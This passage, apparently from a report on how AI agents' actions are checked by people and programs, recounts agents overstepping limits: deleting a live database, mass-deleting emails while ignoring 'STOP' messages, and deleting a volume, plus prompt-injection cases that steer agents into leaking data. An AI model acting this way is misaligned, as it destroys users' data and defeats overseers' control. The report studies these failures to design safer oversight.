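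All the runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, and newer models may be vulnerable to different attacks. The replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the actions the guard held. Even for attacks like these, 29 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate as low as 88%, and the 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi couldn't link to an action may have been harder to stop.

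### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Most tier schemes classify each action separately, but two actions that are harmless alone can do damage together. Reading a private file and opening a web page each change nothing, but an agent that does both can leak the file. The scoring rule by Kang and colleagues rates a sequence by its least reversible step, so it would miss this risk if it rated each step as fully reversible.

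Earlier actions can also make later ones harder to undo. Suppose an agent reduces how long a company keeps its backups from 30 days to one, a setting it could change back in seconds. Two days later it deletes a volume that the operator's list describes as restorable from backup, but the backup has expired. The list's labels for both actions were correct when someone wrote them. A program could prevent this by confirming, immediately before the deletion, that a usable backup exists.

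The session guard deals with one such combination, reading and then sending, but an operator can't list every harmful combination in advance. For actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits on what the agent can do. For example, an operator can run the agent in an isolated copy of the system, restrict which files and networks it can reach, and cap how many requests it makes and how much it spends. These restrictions limit the damage an unforeseen sequence could do.

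Another approach is to divide the steps between two agents, so that neither can complete the harmful sequence alone. In an example from Eisenach and colleagues, one agent can read a company's private source code but can't access the internet. A second can search the web but can't see the code. The first sends the second a question, such as a request for recent work on some method, and gets a summary back.

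This puts a limit on how much of the code can leak. Let S be the private code, M the messages that the first agent sends, E everything the second agent sends to the outside world, and Z the public information available to it. If each exchange contains k bytes of messages, then:

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

Here I(S; E | Z) is the mutual information between S and E given Z, which measures how much someone who already knows Z could learn about the code from what the second agent sends out. The first inequality holds because the second agent gets information about the code only from the messages. The second inequality holds because k bytes can contain at most 8k bits. If the first agent sends one 100-byte question, at most 800 bits can leak, however many websites the second agent visits.

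800 bits is more than enough to leak a password, so the question itself may still need a check. But checking one short question is far easier than checking all of an agent's web traffic. The limit holds only if the messages always have the same length and the agents can't communicate any other way, such as through shared files or message timing. L3M doesn't yet enforce these conditions. It also doesn't prevent an operator from giving a single agent both the code and unrestricted web access.

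The same idea works against incoming malicious instructions. When an agent needs a fact from an untrusted web page, a program can give the page to a second agent that has no permissions and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as its answer. An attacker who wrote the page can make that answer wrong, but can't pass instructions to the main agent.

### When the label is wrong

A tier rule also fails if the agent or the checker is mistaken about what the action applies to. A pharmacy error of this kind had terrible consequences in Nashville in August 2026. Four patients due for joint replacements at Ascension Saint Thomas Midtown received potassium phosphate instead of the anaesthetic mepivacaine, as the hospital's owner has confirmed (Ascension, 2026).

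WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, describes what happened, based on the state's investigation report. The day before the operations, a pharmacy technician picked up the wrong vials. Both drugs are clear liquids, and their vials have similar white labels with black lettering and yellow rectangles. The technician tried to scan the vials, but the scan appeared not to work, and the computer accepted typed details instead. Two more technicians didn't notice the mistake, and one of them filled the syringes, photographed each step and threw the vials away. A pharmacist reviewed the photographs and records for 29 seconds, approved the syringes and attached labels for the anaesthetic.

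An anaesthesiologist then injected the drug into the patients' spines. When investigators last had contact with them, one was on life support and the other three had not regained feeling in their lower bodies.

Concentrated potassium phosphate is a high-alert drug, but the hospital had not marked its vials with a warning. A warning might have alerted the technicians. But a policy requiring a second check for potassium phosphate would not have applied once the drug was recorded as mepivacaine. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* argues that every policy that covers only selected drugs has this weakness, because staff can only apply it to the drug they think they have.

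The blog illustrates the point with an anonymous account from a nurses' forum, which the blogger could not verify. A nurse scanned a vial of insulin and a vial of another drug, then drew each into the syringe meant for the other. A second nurse correctly verified the patient, the order, the dose and the label on the insulin vial. Those checks did not reveal what was in the syringes, and the patient received a whole vial of insulin intravenously.

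The argument holds for rules that depend on a drug's name, but a hospital can base a rule on something staff are less likely to get wrong. Ascension now requires a second pharmacist to check all medicines prepared for spinal injection, regardless of the label. That rule would have applied to the mislabelled syringes, but the pharmacist would have caught the error only by comparing the vials with the order, since two clear liquids look the same in a syringe. Ascension also requires staff to stop and resolve any scanner alert for a spinal drug. This may be the more important change, because the scanner identifies the actual vial and the technician could bypass it.

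A few weeks before the Nashville error, an AI agent similarly used the wrong database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), relays a developer's account from Reddit. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal web project and let it run commands and fix problems. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. The comparison requires a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave Prisma the address of the live database.

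Prisma reset all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. Two disappeared because the instructions Prisma used to rebuild the database were out of date and didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild the site. The developer's post is the only source for this account, though it is specific about the command and why it did damage.

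A rule based on command names could easily have let "prisma migrate diff" through, because "diff" usually means a comparison that changes nothing. Antipov passes on advice to require confirmation for all "prisma migrate" commands, which would have held this one. But the developer would have seen a request to compare two structures and had to notice that the shadow address belonged to the live database.

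Basing the rule on the command's target would be safer. A program could look up every database address in a command and refuse to let the agent use a live database as a shadow. If the lookup fails, the program should hold the command rather than let the agent enter the answer itself, which would repeat the pharmacy's mistake. The developer could also have given the agent a read-only login to the live database, so Prisma could not have emptied it.

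### Thirteen actions and their tiers

The table below sorts common actions into four tiers. **Free** actions run without a check. **Program** actions run if an ordinary program approves them, and otherwise go to a person. **Person** actions always wait for a person. **Withheld** actions are ones the agent has no permission to take. An action that isn't in the table should wait for a person until someone classifies it.

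The tier assignments are judgements for a medium-sized company that regularly tests its backups and delays deletions by 48 hours. A company without these safeguards should put some actions in a stricter tier.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Tier | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file or draft an email | Nothing to undo, or discard the draft | Low | Free | None |
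| Edit a private file | Yes, from a snapshot | Low | Program | Confirm that the snapshot exists before the edit |
| Open a web page after reading private data | No, if the address leaks data | Moderate to high | Program | Allow only approved sites |
| Send a customer a routine email | Partly, with a correction | Low | Program | Match the address to the customer's record and block attachments |
| Email personal data to an outsider | No | High | Person | Compare the recipient and attachment with the original request |
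| Pay a known supplier's small invoice | Usually, through a credit | Low | Program | Recalculate the total, match the account number and apply a daily limit |
| Pay a new or changed bank account | Rarely | High | Person | Confirm the account by calling a number already on file |
| Delete a staging volume | Yes, for 48 hours | Low | Program | Look up which environment the volume belongs to |
| Delete backups | No | Severe | Withheld | None, because backups expire on a fixed schedule |
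| Suspend a user's account for an hour | Yes, it ends automatically | Moderate | Program | Limit the number of suspensions and exempt emergency accounts |
| Give someone access to customer records | Only the access, not what they have read | High | Person | Ask the person responsible for the records whether the access is needed |
| Publish a new web page | No | Low to severe | Person | Read the final version, including attached files |
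| Order a high-alert drug | Yes, until a nurse gives it | Severe | Person | Have a pharmacist recalculate the dose and judge whether it suits the patient |

Deleting the staging volume could arguably be allowed without a check, since the company could restore it, but a quick lookup would catch the mistake that the PocketOS agent made.

Suspending an account is more contentious. Waghmare and Sufi class every access change as hard to recover from, so their policy would require approval for each suspension. Ghanem would let an agent impose a block that expires automatically, which seems better when a thief has the user's password. Suspensions need a limit because an attacker could otherwise trick the agent into locking out the whole company.

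Granting a person access can't always be undone. An administrator can remove the permission in a minute, but the person may already have copied the records. By contrast, L3M lets an agent create a helper agent without review, because the helper can receive only permissions the agent already has, plus a few that come with the helper's place in the system. The program tier would be enough for that kind of grant.

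Publishing actions vary too much for one tier to suit every company. A wrong opening time on a shop's website does little harm, while releasing financial results early could break the law. A company that publishes hundreds of routine updates a day could let a program approve those that change only a few specified fields, such as opening hours, and have a person approve the rest.

Deleting backups is in the withheld tier because an agent has no good reason to do it. A schedule can remove old backups, and an administrator can delete some by hand if storage runs out. A mistaken deletion would take away the company's means of recovering from other mistakes.

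When an agent orders the high-alert drug, a pharmacist has to review the order, not just handle the drug, before the hospital releases it, because the nurse's later barcode scan can't catch a wrong order. The pharmacist should work out the dose before seeing the agent's figure. In an emergency, when waiting for a pharmacist could be more dangerous than a wrong dose, a doctor should place the order instead of the agent.

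## A person as the second checker

When an approval gate makes an agent wait for a person, that person can still miss a mistake. People approve nearly everything that coding agents ask them to, and in experiments they often let planted errors through. How many they catch depends partly on what the screen shows them, how many requests they have already handled and how well they know the system.

### How an approval gate works

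Suppose an agent wants to pay an invoice. With a gate in place, the payment goes through five steps:

1. The agent writes a tool call that names the amount and the account.
2. The gate, a separate program, stores the call instead of passing it to the bank.
3. The gate shows a person the call, along with whatever records they need to judge it.
4. The person approves or refuses.
5. After an approval, the gate sends the stored call to the bank, once.

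This works only if the agent has no other route to the bank, so the gate, not the agent, should have the bank login. At PocketOS, a gate inside the coding tool could have missed a deletion sent with the stray token, but a gate at Railway would have held it.

An approval should cover only what the person saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that ties each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient under review, and checks again if any of them changes. The approval should also be tied to the file's contents. If a person approves sending "report.csv" and the agent then rewrites the file, the name still matches, so the gate should send a copy it saved at the time of review.

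If nobody answers, the gate should keep holding the action. In the experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), by contrast, people overseeing an agent approved its actions by letting a recording play on, and objected by skipping. That is convenient in a laboratory, but it would let a real payment go through while the overseer was away from the screen.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. A developer who refuses to let an agent delete one volume probably doesn't want it to try the next one.

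### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue's agent, an open-source one called OpenClaw, deleted emails without approval. Yue had told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts reproduced by Willison (2026), but the rule to wait existed only as that instruction to the agent.

The instruction to wait had worked on a small test inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session fills that space, the agent compresses its earlier text, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this compaction, and according to Yue, the compressed version left out the instruction.

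The agent then began deleting emails in bulk. Yue messaged it from a phone every minute from 6:00 to 6:03, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting. Yue ran to the computer and killed all the processes on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost, though it is an AI-generated summary.

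Yue's explanation is plausible, but the agent might instead have kept the instruction and failed to follow it. A gate would have helped in either case, because the email service would have received no deletion command until Yue approved one. Yue is very unlikely to have approved a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list.

The stop messages had the same weakness as the original instruction, because both were only text for the model to act on. So a stop button should also work outside the agent, for example by cutting off its access to the inbox.

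### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes such rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop reading them.

The approval rates alone don't prove that users were reviewing carelessly. If an agent gets one action in 500 wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of its requests. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent had become more reliable.

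People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Because all the reports describe incidents, we can't use them to estimate how often automatic approval goes well.

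*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A gate that no longer requires confirmation for actions the user usually approves could therefore turn approvals given out of fatigue into permanent rules.

The longest record of people reviewing agents' work comes from open-source software. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

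Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. If the code improved, reviewers would find less to comment on and approve more of it, even if they read every line. All four main agents received updates during the study. The researchers found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, which counts against better code as the explanation, but experience and date are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time. The study can't settle the question without measuring how many bad changes got through.

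### Experiments with planted errors

In the Anthropic test mentioned earlier, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The company had hired testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only 5% of the time later.

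Anthropic sells the automatic checker that it compared with these testers. The testers weren't risking their own code, so people at work might do better. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

People outside the software industry did much better in a different test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had them supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far and allowed 94.1% of those the task needed.

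The 59.6% probably understates how well participants noticed overreach. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome unasked. Excluding that call, the share they blocked rises to about 68%. But they still let the assistant read private messages 35% of the time and post publicly that the user was travelling 21% of the time.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 programmers each worked with a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the basic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The programmers knew that the checks were incomplete, yet they caught and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence is therefore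 a poor reason to skip a further check. The time programmers spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

Detection rates were lowest among people who had not been asked to look for errors. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, participants had to pick the best candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained hidden instructions to the agent. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd, compared with 20% when a reminder appeared beside every answer and 25% when an alert interrupted the work if the output was suspicious. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily, though some participants may have been concentrating on the task.

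These studies measured different things, so an operator shouldn't average their detection rates. The difference in how often errors appeared probably matters a lot in practice. Yan's participants faced overreach in more than a third of requests, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Real errors are usually rare, so a real gate is probably more like Anthropic's test.

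### What the reviewer should see

A prompt that shows only the agent's own summary primes the reviewer, as the nurse's remark about the insulin primed a colleague.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people review agents' requests when they have fuller information. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what the user said and where the report's contents came from.

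Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact tool call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, the user's original request and a log of every step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
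| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted 95% interval for its effect runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Stating it made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People wrongly approved seven of 30 such requests with each of the last two screens.

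The fuller screens also seem to have caused more false stops, which would matter more in real use. If 20 of 10,000 requests were wrong, then at these rates the fullest screen would catch about six more errors than the short description but cause about 580 more false stops. The actual number of extra false stops is probably lower, since people who see few unsafe requests are likely to refuse less often.

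An agent's explanations can mislead the person checking its work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use the Magentic-UI prototype (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). One of them, ordering food, believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart held two. In a later study, another 12 people judged the agent's answers using a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

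Hossain's fullest screen includes a statement of combined effect, which could mislead people in the same way if it were wrong. Its advantage is that a program compiles it from recorded events, without using the agent's account, and links it to those events. Hossain and colleagues want a further study with deliberately false statements, which would be a much harder test of the design.

For some actions, the reviewer can check independently. Before showing the agent's payment, the gate could display the invoice and prompt the reviewer to enter the amount and account number. A program would then compare these entries with the agent's. Before a deletion, the reviewer could look up the volume and enter which environment it belongs to. Many services already have users type the name of whatever they are about to delete, but this adds little if the name is on the screen to copy.

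None of the experiments described here tested this kind of blind entry, so the case for it rests on the hospital evidence about calculations. Blind entry also takes longer and, like any recalculation, won't expose a fraudulent invoice. A judgement such as whether a web page is fit to publish has no single answer to enter, so the reviewer could instead read the page and the original request before the agent's explanation.

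### Who should review, and how much

In Dissanayake's study, advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that a reviewer needs expertise in the work more than experience with agents.

Li and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their own study. Participants with technical expertise noticed problems less often than others did (6.8% against 9.6% with only the initial notice), a result they call the "Expert's Paradox". A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The two findings are also compatible, because skill helps people who are examining the work but may do little for people who aren't.

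Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, despite its testers' poor results. The recommendation makes sense if the reviewer is an engineer who knows the system and has time to investigate, but much less if it is whichever user happens to be present.

The best reviewer for a deletion is often the person responsible for the data, not the developer who gave the agent its task. The developer wants the task finished and has been following the agent's reasoning, so they are already inclined to agree with it. But the other person has to learn the background, which delays the action, and a small company may have nobody but the developer to ask. The reviewer also needs access to the records and the authority to say no.

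Even a good reviewer can handle only a limited number of requests. If a gate sent requests as often as Waghmare and Sufi's session guard, a company with 500 harmless runs a day would get nearly 790 requests a day. At 33 seconds each, the time taken on Hossain's most detailed screen, one person would need more than seven hours without a break to review them all.

These studies don't establish how many requests a person can safely review in a day, which surely depends on how hard the requests are. Anthropic's results suggest that there is reason to worry well before 50 in a session. A cap would protect the reviewer's attention, but requests above it would have to wait, and colleagues would soon press for quick approvals. Reducing the number of requests is usually better, either by removing permissions or by letting a program decide the simple ones.

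Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing anyone who approves a long run of requests. Rotation spreads the work, but it can put a request in front of someone who doesn't know the system. Long runs of approvals are normal when errors are rare. If one request in 500 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer has about a 90% chance of approving 50 in a row (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90), so auditing these runs would mostly flag people who had done nothing wrong.

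### Keeping reviewers alert with test requests

Planted errors can separate careful reviewers from careless ones, since only the careful ones reject them. They may also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. Programmers in Dissanayake's study caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the drop remained after the researchers accounted for differences in task difficulty.

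Telling people how they did might have a more lasting effect. The programmers saw their results after three tasks, and their detection rate for hidden defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Some of that rise could be due to practice, because every participant got the feedback and there was no comparison group.

One objection to test requests is that they take up the attention they are meant to protect. Another is that frequent tests make reviewers more vigilant, so the measured detection rate is too high. That would be a problem if the operator stopped testing after a month. If the tests continue permanently, reviewers stay more vigilant and the rate is accurate, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

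The results for one reviewer will be imprecise. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from 36% to 81%, so operators should pool results before drawing conclusions. The gate must never carry out a planted request, even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text its testers saw.

### Approving plans, batches and rules

A person can approve an agent's plan once instead of approving each step. Magentic-UI shows its plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps and must accept the plan before the agent starts. If the agent later needs a new plan, it must get approval again. Mozannar and colleagues expect this to resolve misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix.

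People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. But users may reject a plan just to get a different feature or a simpler design, so the higher rate doesn't mean they are better at catching dangerous actions.

The main objection to plan approval is that a plan leaves out details that don't exist yet. "Send the report to the auditor" is a good plan, but the reviewer can't know that the report will contain raw invoices. Plan approval therefore works best if the gate holds any action the plan didn't mention. At PocketOS, a plan to fix a routine problem in staging would presumably not have included deleting a volume, so the gate would have stopped the deletion. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the plan and separately confirming any step that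 is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

Batch approval has a similar weakness. An accounts clerk who approves 200 payments at once by checking the total and the file of bank details could easily miss one wrong payment. The gate could require separate approval for each payment that is unusually large or goes to a new account.

People can also set rules in advance, but in Yan's study this protected them less than being asked about every action. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the simulated day. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Overall, they blocked about 40%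 of overreach, compared with 59.6% for the group without rules.

Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan assigned some later participants directly to this group instead of at random, so the groups may also have differed from the start. Either way, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so it is no substitute for removing a permission the agent never needs.

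### Rules that require two people

Companies have long required two people for large payments. Under dual authorisation, one employee enters a payment, and the bank doesn't send it until a second employee approves it. The bank's system is an approval gate outside both the company and the agent.

An agent can prepare payments if its login can't approve them. A company that previously had two employees look at each payment would then have only one. For its largest payments, it should probably still require two people in addition to the agent. It must also keep the approvers' logins away from the agent, or the agent could approve payments it prepared.

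Extra approvers don't help much if the same screen misleads them all. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent nearly $900 million. All three people required to approve the transfer did so. According to the federal court's findings, they believed that setting one field in the payment software would keep the loan's principal inside the bank, but they needed to set three. The error was exogenous, arising from the form they all relied on, so a third approver didn't protect against it. A screen that showed the total leaving the bank might have prevented the mistake.

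The EU AI Act also has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive the second person as disproportionate. Those are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm. The rule also doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

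The requirement is not yet binding. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

The article requires two people to verify a match "separately" but doesn't specify whether the second may know the first one's answer. Both may also start from the face that the system picked, which could bias them. The Act's preamble suggests that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically, but the log wouldn't show how either person decided. A stricter procedure would give each person the camera image and several similar faces, without marking the system's choice, and let them answer that none match.

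## A model or program as the second checker

Software can check every tool call an agent makes, and it won't start approving requests out of habit. An ordinary program can test an action against fixed rules, a second AI model can judge whether it makes sense, or a second model can redo the work so that a program can compare the two results. Each method lets through errors that another might catch.

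### Testing an action against fixed rules

A program that applies a fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. It can refuse any payment above $5,000, or any payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier's record. Before a deletion, it can do a dry run, which lists everything the command would delete without deleting it, and refuse the command if the list includes anything outside the folder the user named.

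Hospitals use barcode scanners as a second checker, but a scanner will accept the wrong drug if the doctor ordered it. Similarly, a program that matches account numbers will approve a payment for goods that never arrived. It will also approve a payment to a thief who has changed the account number in the supplier's record, because the two numbers match.

Many instructions are hard to turn into rules. Developers often write security instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads but isn't forced to follow. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates how many of these instructions the tool's built-in controls could enforce. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6%, and human labels suggested that this was too high. For example, permission rules can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because they don't inspect what a file contains. A separate program could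 search files for text that looks like a password, but it would miss one in an unusual format.

Software tests are fixed rules too, and wrong code can pass them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) reports on 6,973 patches to Django, a popular tool for building websites. All had passed their tests, but a stricter evaluation rejected 1,162 of them, or about one in six.

### Having a model judge the action

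A second model can apply instructions that nobody could write as a rule. If a user asks an agent to tidy up old files and the agent starts emptying a shared folder, the second model may notice that the request didn't cover colleagues' work. This kind of plausibility review can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw.

A model's verdicts are less dependable than a program's. Ghanem cites a study in which trivial name changes in code flipped GPT-4's verdict on whether the code was secure in about one case in six. GPT-4 is an old model, but an operator still has no reason to ask any model whether two account numbers match when a program can check. A model also can't use facts that nobody gives it, such as which environment a volume ID belongs to.

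Agents are poor checkers of their own work, though asking them is the easiest way to get a second opinion. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and computer actions, either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the model had just produced them. In one test, a correct patch outscored an incorrect one 99% of the time in a fresh conversation. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch as a follow-up, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed an attacker's planted instructions if they had just written it themselves.

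The bias came mostly from the patch's position in the conversation, so an operator can easily reduce it by starting a new session for every check. Neither telling a model that it had written the patch nor giving it more time to reason made much difference.

### Having a model redo the work

A second model can also work out a payment from the invoice, or write a program from the same specification, without seeing the first result. If the results differ, the gate holds the action. This is the closest automatic equivalent of two nurses calculating a dose separately. It can catch reasoning errors that no rule covers, but only if a program can compare the answers. It would not work for a product web page, for example, because two good versions would still differ.

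Comparing results also fails if both models make the same mistake. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote a program to decide when to launch an interceptor missile. This time, five coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial screen. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

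Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs measured the circle that passes through all three, even though a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. The other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them must have failed on much the same inputs. Voting removed unusual errors, such as those of one program that failed 10,469 times, but did little about the error that programs had in common.

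*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much mixing models helps, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs from a mix of models delivered 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were unrelated, compared with 24% for five programs from one model. Asking for an unconventional solution hardly changed which tests a program failed, so an operator can't get independence just by rewording the prompt.

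The groups from a single model were still more reliable overall, with 94% fully correct against 91% for mixed groups, probably because the strongest models supplied more of the single-model groups. A weak second model isn't worth choosing just because it is different from the first.

### How often models share mistakes

Models used as judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who were both wrong would probably also agree more than 33% of the time.

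Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about two percentage points after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models sharing more of their errors. Choosing a second model from another company therefore does little to guarantee independence. Ghanem points out that different companies train their models on much of the same public text and code.

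Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of unrelated judges that would be equally informative:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. At this correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong.

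Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Still, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on all three datasets of this kind.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasting may overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes every well-informed forecaster wrong in the same direction.

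Judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a test with known answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports a similar preference in all four model families it covers.

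Most of these studies used exam-style questions and outdated models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but Kim's and Goel's teams found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. An operator should probably assume that two leading models will miss many of the same mistakes until a test on its own actions suggests otherwise.

### Measuring a checker's independence from the agent

An operator needs to know how often the checker misses this particular agent's errors. Ghanem proposes a measure of this, the coincident-failure ratio, written ρ:

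ρ = P(escape) ÷ (P(error) × P(miss))

P(error) is the share of the agent's actions that are wrong. P(miss) is the share of errors the checker misses when the errors come from somewhere other than the agent. P(escape) is the share of all the agent's actions that are wrong and get past the checker.

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong and the checker misses 10% of errors planted by a person. If the checker is independent of the agent, 0.2% of all actions will be errors that the checker misses. If the actual figure is 0.6%, the checker is missing 30% of the agent's own errors, three times its miss rate on the planted ones, so ρ is 3.

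The formula comes from the same reasoning about hard and easy errors that applies to two checkers. Let b be the chance that the agent makes an error in a given situation, and t the chance that the checker then misses it. If nothing else connects the two, then:

P(escape) = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

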